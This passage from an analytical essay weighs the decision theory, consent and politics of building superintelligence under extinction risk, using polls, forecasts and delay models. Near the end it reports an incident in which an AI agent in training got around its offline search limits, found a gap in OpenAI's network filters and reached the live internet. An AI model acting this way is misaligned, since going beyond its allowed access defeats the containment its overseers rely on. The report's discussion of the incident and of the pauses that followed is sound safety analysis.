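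Leben tries to avoid this result by counting only plausible risks. He treats extinction as an infinite loss, so a plausible risk of it outweighs any finite benefit. He considers the risk of extinction from AI plausible, which seems to rule out building it. But he also finds it plausible that humanity will go extinct because it failed to build AI. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, so AI's ordinary benefits justify building it.

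If both risks were plausible, a 10% risk of extinction from building AI would cancel out a 0.1% risk from not building it, because a tenth of an infinite loss is no larger than a thousandth of one. This is hard to accept, since anyone who cares about survival should care about the difference between the two risks. The threshold also excludes small risks that add up. If it were 1%, a 0.9% risk wouldn't count at all, yet ten independent risks of that size give an 8.6% chance of extinction.

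### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Maximising expected value has the opposite problem, because it can mean giving up almost anything for a tiny chance of something large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a thousand trillion days of happy life tomorrow. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, the offer gives you 1,000 days on average, surely worth more than your wallet. If you were more sceptical, the mugger could promise more.

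Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The mugging works with finite payoffs, which makes it harder to dismiss.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty extends beyond expected value. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting them, so each seems well worth making. But after 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life at all.

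Only three responses are possible, and Beckstead and Thomas think all of them are unattractive. A reckless person accepts every exchange. A timid person at some point refuses a very slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. A person who rejects transitivity says that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Buchak's theory doesn't help. If chances are squared, each exchange lowers the prize's weight by about 0.2% but multiplies the prize by ten, so someone as cautious as Sheila would accept all 50,000 exchanges. She would stop only if her utility had a ceiling, as in Jones's model when gamma is above 1, and that would make her timid.

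Timidity has strange results too. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can make it save ten times as many, except that in one in every hundred cases where it works, it will save 999 instead. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves a vast number of people with a probability of 9.9% and nobody the rest of the time. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original machine, even though every change clearly made it better.

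A ceiling on value can also make decisions here depend on what has happened in distant galaxies. If enough good things have already happened elsewhere, the universe may be close to the ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas rightly find this implausible.

Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. That lets you keep your wallet, but the result depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and if you ignored each of them, you would ignore the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only unusually good or bad outcomes, but their version is still timid.

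In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a response to this paradox, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that people can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational. That conclusion is reasonable for the devil's 50,000th offer. It is less convincing for a 10% risk and a prize of 1.2, because those numbers are ordinary and the theory works as well there as it does for insurance or surgery.

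A 10% risk of extinction from AI is too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes do. The expected number of deaths is 800 million among people already alive, so the danger is enormous without any appeal to future generations. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The case for pressing the button isn't Pascalian at these odds either, since success is likely and doesn't need to be enormously valuable. Cowen's game becomes Pascalian when someone keeps playing, because the argument eventually depends on a tiny chance of billions of Earths.

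A very small extinction risk may be Pascalian too, if it seems important only because of the number of possible future people. Häggström's one-in-a-million risk justifies precautions even if only people now alive count. If the risk were one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among them would be 0.008, and removing the risk would be worth $80,000 at $10 million per life. Including 10¹⁶ future people raises that to about $100 billion. A developer's case for spending $1 billion on the precaution would then depend entirely on multiplying a vast number by a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

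## Consent of the people put at risk

Even if accepting a favourable gamble is rational, one person may not be entitled to accept it for everyone else. Häggström illustrates this objection with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would say no.

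Häggström wrote this on August 6, 2025, when Sam Altman was about to release GPT-5, and he compares Altman's decision with the driver's. Both aims are harmless, since the driver wants a quicker journey and Altman wants a useful product for millions of people. In both cases, the worst outcome is far worse than the intended outcome is good. But we know the odds in the taxi, whereas nobody had a reliable estimate for GPT-5. GPT-5 could also do much more good than saving five minutes, and might kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver asks his passengers, while Altman had asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

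The lack of permission clearly matters. The higher stakes may not, because the loss has to be weighed against the gain. A passenger with 40 years left who accepted the jump's 1% risk to gain five minutes would lose nearly five months of life on average. The gain and loss would be equal at a risk of about one in four million. Taking such a risk for a slightly better chatbot might be a similarly bad trade, but taking it for a cure for ageing wouldn't be.

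The passengers should therefore refuse the jump whether or not the driver needs their permission. To consider consent separately, suppose jumping would also give everyone in the car ten more healthy years. Their average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 49.5, and most passengers would probably agree to the jump. The driver should still ask, because he doesn't know how much each of them wants the extra years or fears a crash, and many people would say he has no right to decide for them even if he guesses correctly.

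OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't settle whether the company was entitled to take the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of sending a very heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing. Most people would call this a bad decision even if the bridge held.

### The immortality machine

In an online argument about AI companies, one participant imagines a machine with a 51% chance of making you immortal and a 49% chance of killing you. The participant thinks it would be a heinous crime for the inventor to point it at you without your permission, and that the heads of AI companies are doing the same thing on a much larger scale.

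A good average can't be enough to justify this gamble, because almost everyone would agree that the inventor may not use the machine on a stranger, even though its average result is excellent. Even if "immortal" meant only Bostrom's 1,400 years, the machine would give you about 714 years on average, compared with the 40 you might otherwise have.

Another participant replied that vaccines occasionally kill people, and that we give them to children who can't meaningfully consent. Societies also accept environmental and safety trade-offs that lead to some deaths, without asking everyone who might die.

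The reply refutes the rule that nobody may ever endanger another person without permission, but it is a much weaker defense of the machine. The risk from an ordinary vaccine is tiny, and no health authority would approve one that killed 49% of the children who received it. A parent also usually agrees on the child's behalf, and the vaccine protects the child from a disease.

It is hard to say where between those two risks permission becomes necessary. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would still violate them. If any chance did, you couldn't drive a car in a town where other people live. But a fixed limit on the chance seems arbitrary, since stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

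*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two principles that don't depend on a fixed limit, one collectivist and one individualist. Under the collectivist principle, you may expose me to a risk if the benefit to anyone, including you, is large enough. Under the individualist principle, the benefit to me has to outweigh my risk. The developer who gains while everyone else gets nothing fails the individualist test at any risk above zero. A developer who shared 1,400 years of life with everyone could pass it at a 10% risk, at least for people who want to live that long.

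The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a position between these. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Motorists, for example, endanger one another, and in return they all get to drive. Hardly anyone can build a superintelligence, so the public can't get a matching right to endanger the developers and would have to get a share of the benefits instead. A promise to share them might not be enough, because a company that controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the promise.

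### A veto for everyone

Doctors usually avoid these difficulties by asking the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a single patient can veto some treatments even when many expert physicians recommend them. This is a problem for Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds.

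With the button, one person's refusal would decide the matter for everybody, whereas a patient who refuses surgery doesn't stop anyone else from having it. If each of eight billion people had a veto and a one-in-a-billion chance of using it, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

Hansson argues that informed consent doesn't work for projects that affect large groups. Giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit such projects, including most of the technology that has made people richer. Anything weaker, he says, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so it isn't informed consent. Häggström accepts this argument but still thinks AI companies need the population's collective consent.

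A veto also protects people only from what others do. Someone dying of cancer could veto the launch of a superintelligence but couldn't veto a delay, although they might die waiting for a cure. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to develop a cure for them, which would justify treating the two cases differently, but a strict utilitarian would consider them equally bad.

Some philosophers replace actual consent with what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the society with the highest expected utility, which favours pressing whenever the gamble is good on average. John Rawls thought they would follow the maximin rule, which suggests refusing. Hypothetical consent therefore doesn't settle the disagreement about risk from the previous section, and it doesn't involve the agreement of any real person.

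### Votes, regulators and payments

A majority vote avoids the veto problem but overrules the minority. If 60% of humanity voted to press the button, 3.2 billion people would face the risk against their will. Democracies routinely overrule minorities, but the losers can normally campaign to reverse the decision later, which would be impossible after an extinction.

Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central and voters are well informed about it. National elections would still leave most of the people at risk without a vote. Only about 4% of humanity lives in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and children can't vote in any of the relevant countries. American parties don't offer a clear choice on AI either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

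Regulators could decide on the public's behalf, as they already do for nuclear power and aviation. They would need a legal limit on the probability of extinction, a way to measure that probability, and authority over every developer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford, reports experts' views on limits of this kind. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

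Of all 98 statements, the experts most strongly rejected letting AI companies alone set the limits (average score −1.43). They also disliked leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They supported consulting the people most affected (1.04) more than consulting the public (0.66), but the two groups are the same when the risk is human extinction, because it would affect everyone.

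The experts had no strong view on how to set a risk limit. They mildly supported using expert opinion, limits from other industries or cost-benefit analysis (each about 0.6), and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life. They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding the limit should automatically stop a release, mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. No statement proposed an acceptable probability of extinction.

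The survey's respondents were experts, many of them from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so their answers don't show what the public thinks. Schuett and colleagues also held an open consultation, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey.

Developers would have to pay compensation before taking the risk, because nobody could collect it after an extinction. At the usual valuation of $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion for everyone. A large AI company might be able to raise that. A 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion, which is more than six years of the world's economic output. Most people are much poorer than Americans and might accept less, but then the developer would be saving money by endangering the poor.

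Paying people for a risk isn't the same as getting their permission, either. A taxi driver who gave each passenger $100,000 and then jumped the bridge without asking would still have done something wrong. The payment would be a fair offer if the passengers could refuse it and stay off the bridge, but offering the same choice about the button would again mean giving everyone a veto.

### What pollsters have asked

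No government has asked its citizens to accept a stated risk of extinction. The closest thing is probably a survey from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the results, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives them in more detail.

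Participants first read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. They then said how such AI should be developed, if at all.

Other pollsters have asked about AI in general. The Pew Research Center published the wording of one such question in *PI 2026.06.17 Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) and the answers in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First for Politico. The poll that Labow describes, by the research centre AP-NORC, had 2,140 participants, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives its full results on the pace of AI development.

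| Poll of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable, 16% through normal business or as fast as possible; most of the rest were in between |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
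| Politico, September 2026 | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

Large majorities want more caution than they think they are getting, but these answers don't show how people would vote on the button, because none of the questions gives a probability of catastrophe or specifies what success would bring. People can also think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. A truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times report was most worried about losing his job.

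Even people thinking about extinction may want to slow down and press the button later. In one earlier example, people who care only about those now alive should wait about 11 years and then press at a 6% risk. They would tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and support a pause, yet they would accept a higher risk than Chace's lowest figure. Someone else might be happy with the pace of today's chatbots but never want anyone to build a superintelligence.

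The Future of Life Institute survey suggests that many people see good reasons on both sides. In Bryson Gillette's figures, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it. At least 24% must therefore have said both. The survey didn't include a question about which reason they found stronger.

People in that survey could support more than one policy. Of all respondents, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was at least as popular, so some of them must have supported both. When Politico's pollsters made people choose between pausing and continuing, fewer than half chose a pause.

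CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A vote on the button could miss this because Chace's audiences can only vote yes or no. Hansson's further objection to informed consent is that it asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also have a say in the alternatives. Chace doesn't offer the most popular answer in the Future of Life Institute survey, which was to build superhuman AI only after showing that it is safe.

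## Unknown odds, intermediate outcomes and the option to wait

In Chace's laboratory the button is already finished, so nobody can ask him to make it safer first. Premise 1 of the argument is similarly limited because it assumes a single gamble with two outcomes and known odds. Real developers don't know the odds, may get a result far from both utopia and extinction, and can choose when to go ahead.

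### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people spent months predicting disasters and trying to persuade each other. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, they included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

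The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reported that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Estimates from this autumn are no closer together. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% without giving a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

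The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her book *Prophecy*, as quoted in The Irish Times, that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She nevertheless suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but their record on AI gives reason to doubt this. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that they had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that then happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts. This weakens the case for preferring their forecasts because of their general record, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

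Even close agreement wouldn't prove that anyone knew the answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were trained on much of the same writing, so they are probably repeating a figure that people often mention.

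Most of these forecasts also combine p, the risk from pressing the button, with the chance that anyone presses it. A forecast of extinction by 2100, for example, depends on how likely somebody is to build a dangerous AI and how likely that AI is then to kill everyone. If a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 3% but sees only a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, theforecast implies a 6% chance of extinction if it is built.

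Forecasts can also change what they predict, as Véliz argues in a TED Talk summarised by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Russian roulette is different, because the players' beliefs don't affect the number of bullets. Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over AI could raise the risk, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety. A frightening forecast might also lower the risk by leading a developer to take more care.

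### Whether ignorance is a reason to relax

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the sceptical case in detail in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts. AI forecasters have no past extinctions caused by AI to draw on and no comparable theory, so they rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

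Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record can't make these numbers reliable. They compare two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

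They are right that the numbers are unreliable, but that objection applies equally to a developer who says the risk is low enough to press the button. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea" to "it'll be fine", which he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead. Alexander imagines a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and we could list a hundred such stories, only one of which ends with everybody dead. That wouldn't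 make the chance of everybody dying 1%, because the stories needn't be equally likely.

His own rule for total ignorance, that a statement you know nothing about should get a probability of 50%, is less convincing. AI can't have a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of creating a utopia and a 50% chance of changing very little. We can't derive the button's odds from ignorance alone.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) offers a rule for acting without a reliable probability estimate: the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped lead two Cambridge centres that study such risks, was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the danger, because dismissing a real danger would be much worse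 than investigating a false one.

His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened its rubber seals. Engineers had warned against launching, and their managers agreed until NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. If the people in charge had treated the disagreement itself as a reason to wait, the seven crew members would probably have survived.

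Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. At that risk the expected number of deaths is 800, which is easily enough to justify an investigation. But the limit is much too strict as a rule for refusing the gamble on expected value, because refusing at that risk would be right only if success improved the world by less than one part in 10 million.

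People who don't know the odds can still decide by averaging the possibilities they take seriously, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who is 90% sure that the institute's sceptics are right at 0.12%, and gives the other 10% to the concerned group's 20%, should act as though the risk were 2.1%, slightly above the bottom of Chace's range. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers the median answer was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean as 16.2%. Someone with no reason to trust one researcher over another should use the mean. They would then need success to be about 1.19 times as good as the present, rather than the 1.05 times implied by the median. The mean is still an average of guesses, though, and a few extreme answers can move it a long way.

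### The first atomic test

In July 1945, the scientists of the Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb, which some of them had once feared could end the world. They had worried that the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere burned. The possibility horrified Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

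Edward Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Further calculations before the Trinity test seemed to confirm this. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

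Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known report on the question, dated August 14, 1946, 13 months after the test. They found that the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger. But they concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

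The report's date shows that it came after the first test, though Häggström tells the story as if the project went ahead despite the report's last sentence. Some of the remaining doubt probably concerned the far larger hydrogen bombs that scientists were then planning. A weaker version of his point still holds. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts, but he had a motive to say so, as he was trying to show how safe a hydrogen bomb would be. It was 1979 before Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, showed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. The oceans would have needed 20 times as much deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite.

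The people at Trinity had strong evidence that the risk was tiny, and they acted before anyone had fully settled the question. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed to fully understand these risks.

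The comparison is rather generous to AI developers. Konopinski was studying a known reaction, so he could assume the worst about each uncertain quantity and still show that the fire would go out. Nobody has equations for what a superintelligence would try to do, so no developer can make a similar worst-case calculation.

### Futures between utopia and extinction

Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, invented his "big magical button" in 2023 to criticise it. He gave it a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and a similarly tiny chance of killing everyone, then pointed out that he had left out everything in between. If both extremes are very unlikely, one of those intermediate outcomes is almost certain. He quotes the blogger Freddie deBoer, who thinks the best bet is always that the world will mostly carry on as before.

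Romero expected something close to one of two futures that Scott Aaronson had described. In "Futurama", AI can prove hard theorems, but people treat it as a tool and get used to it, as they did with chess computers. "AI-Dystopia" has similar technology but worse social consequences. Romero thought people would probably disagree about which of the two they were living in.

His argument holds only if the two extremes really are very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. The number of ordinary futures we can imagine doesn't make them likely, any more than it does with the aliens. DeBoer's bet has a good record, but it would have one in any world that hadn't yet changed drastically.

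Progress since 2023 has made it much harder to expect a mostly unchanged world. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of AI results in mathematics. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. Romero was partly right, since Futurama allows for an AI that proves theorems. But people in Futurama were supposed to take such an AI in their stride, and Tsimerman is leaving his field partly because of it.

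Romero is still right that intermediate outcomes matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a panel whose median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which would be a great change but neither utopia nor extinction. Some intermediate outcomes are bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%.

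A third outcome is easy to add to the break-even formula. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a moderate result worth M, and that success and catastrophe share the remaining 20%. Pressing comes out ahead when

0.8M + (0.2 − p)H > S

where p is again the probability of catastrophe.

| Moderate result, compared with the present | Break-even risk if success is twice as good as the present | Break-even risk if success is ten times as good |
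|---|---|---|
| No moderate result possible | 50% | 90% |
| 20% worse | 2% | 16% |
| 10% worse | 6% | 17% |
| The same | 10% | 18% |
| 10% better | 14% | 19% |
| 25% better | 20% | 20% |

A likely moderate result greatly lowers the acceptable risk, mainly because it leaves less probability for success. If success would be only twice as good as the present, a small change in how good the moderate result is also matters a lot, because that result is so likely. In the last row, the moderate result is good enough to justify pressing the button even if the remaining 20% were all extinction.

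A 10% chance of extinction therefore does not imply a 90% chance of utopia. If those are the only two outcomes, utopia has to be 1.11 times as good as the present for the gamble to break even. If there is also an 80% chance that nothing much changes, the chance of utopia is only 10%, and it has to be twice as good.

### Pressing later

As in Bostrom's waiting model, a gamble worth taking can still be worth postponing. Suppose a delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but reduce the value of success, H, by 2%. That is roughly the share of people now alive who would die in two and a half years at today's death rate. Pressing now is worth 0.9H, and pressing after the delay is worth 0.95 × 0.98H, or 0.931H. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the value of success by less than about 5.3%.

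The table sets the present at 1.

| Value of success | Never press | Press now | Press after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.86 |

In the first row, waiting turns a bad gamble into a slightly good one. In the other rows, showing that pressing is better than never pressing does not show that anyone should press today.

The safety research doesn't have to be certain to work. If it has some chance of halving the risk and otherwise achieves nothing, the delay is worth the 2% loss as long as that chance is above about 37%.

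Waiting can be worthwhile even when it makes the AI no safer, if people learn more about the odds. Suppose the 10% risk is an average of two equally likely cases, one in which the AI is harmless and one in which it carries a 20% risk. Success is worth 1.1 and not pressing is worth 1. Pressing blindly is worth 0.99, so people should refuse. If a delay that reduced the prize by 2% revealed which case was true, they could press the button only if the AI was harmless. That plan is worth about 1.04. The less we know about the odds, the more such a delay can be worth, provided that people learn something from it and are willing to stop if the news is bad.

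Economists have found reasons both to wait and to hurry. In the spending paper described below, Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may be safer if it shortens the dangerous period before humanity is rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

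### What a lower risk is worth

Besides waiting, society can spend money to make AI safer. In his 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, Jones assumes that society will build the AI anyway and asks what share of its income should go towards making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

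His main example has a one-time extinction risk of 1%, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it. If people spend a share x of their income on safety every year, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93x)

so a total of one year's income, spread over the ten years, removes half of the avoidable part. Jones again uses $10 million per life and a gamma of 2, and he gives future generations no weight.

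The best spending in this example is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks of up to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

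These figures seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, but by his valuation, removing the entire avoidable half of the risk is worth only about 0.6 years' income. The mismatch appears to arise because he measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk and zero for a 1% risk, which matches Jones's result for a 0.1% risk. People who believe the odds that developers usually quote should therefore still want enormous spending on safety, but the case is much weaker for someone who thinks the risk is 1%. The answer also depends on how much safety a given amount of money buys, which nobody knows.

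### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Developers already make choices about timing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed its scaling, including by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about a fifth. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

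OpenAI paused a wider range of work the following month. On September 20, an AI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web for information about a person. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other search engines, eventually found a gap in OpenAI's network filters, and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company first stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further. It resumed the paused work on October 1 but said it would not continue training the model involved.

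OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident proved the first assumption wrong, and information like that makes a delay valuable. If the delay postponed a cure for all causes of death by 11 days, about 1.9 million people would die in the meantime. A 1-in-4,300 risk of extinction would kill as many on average, so the repairs and tests only had to lower the risk by that much to justify the delay.

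It is less clear how much caution the episode shows. OpenAI paused after a failure and decided for itself when the system was safe enough to restart. Testing smaller models first is a sensible way to learn before taking a larger risk, but some dangers may appear only in larger models. In a policy statement that autumn, OpenAI said it would advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

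### In defence of a simple button

A thought experiment can leave things out on purpose. Häggström lists several ways in which releasing GPT-5 differs from jumping a bridge in a taxi, but still uses the comparison because it lets readers think about a deadly risk without first arguing about how AI works.

The button can do the same for people who disagree about AI. Suppose one person wants to build superintelligence and another wants to ban it, and both are asked whether they would press a button with exactly a 2% risk of extinction and a 98% chance of a world without disease. If both would press it, they probably disagree about the real odds, the real benefits or the chance of making AI safer by waiting, and evidence could bring them closer. If only one would, better forecasts may not settle the disagreement. Romero's objection about missing futures doesn't apply to this use, because nobody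 is treating the button as a prediction.

The defence works less well for Chace, who means his scenario to describe real AI development, so it has to include the moderate results and the chance to wait. Someone who votes yes in his lecture hall may still want the developers to stop for two years, and someone who votes no may be willing to press the button once the risk has fallen.
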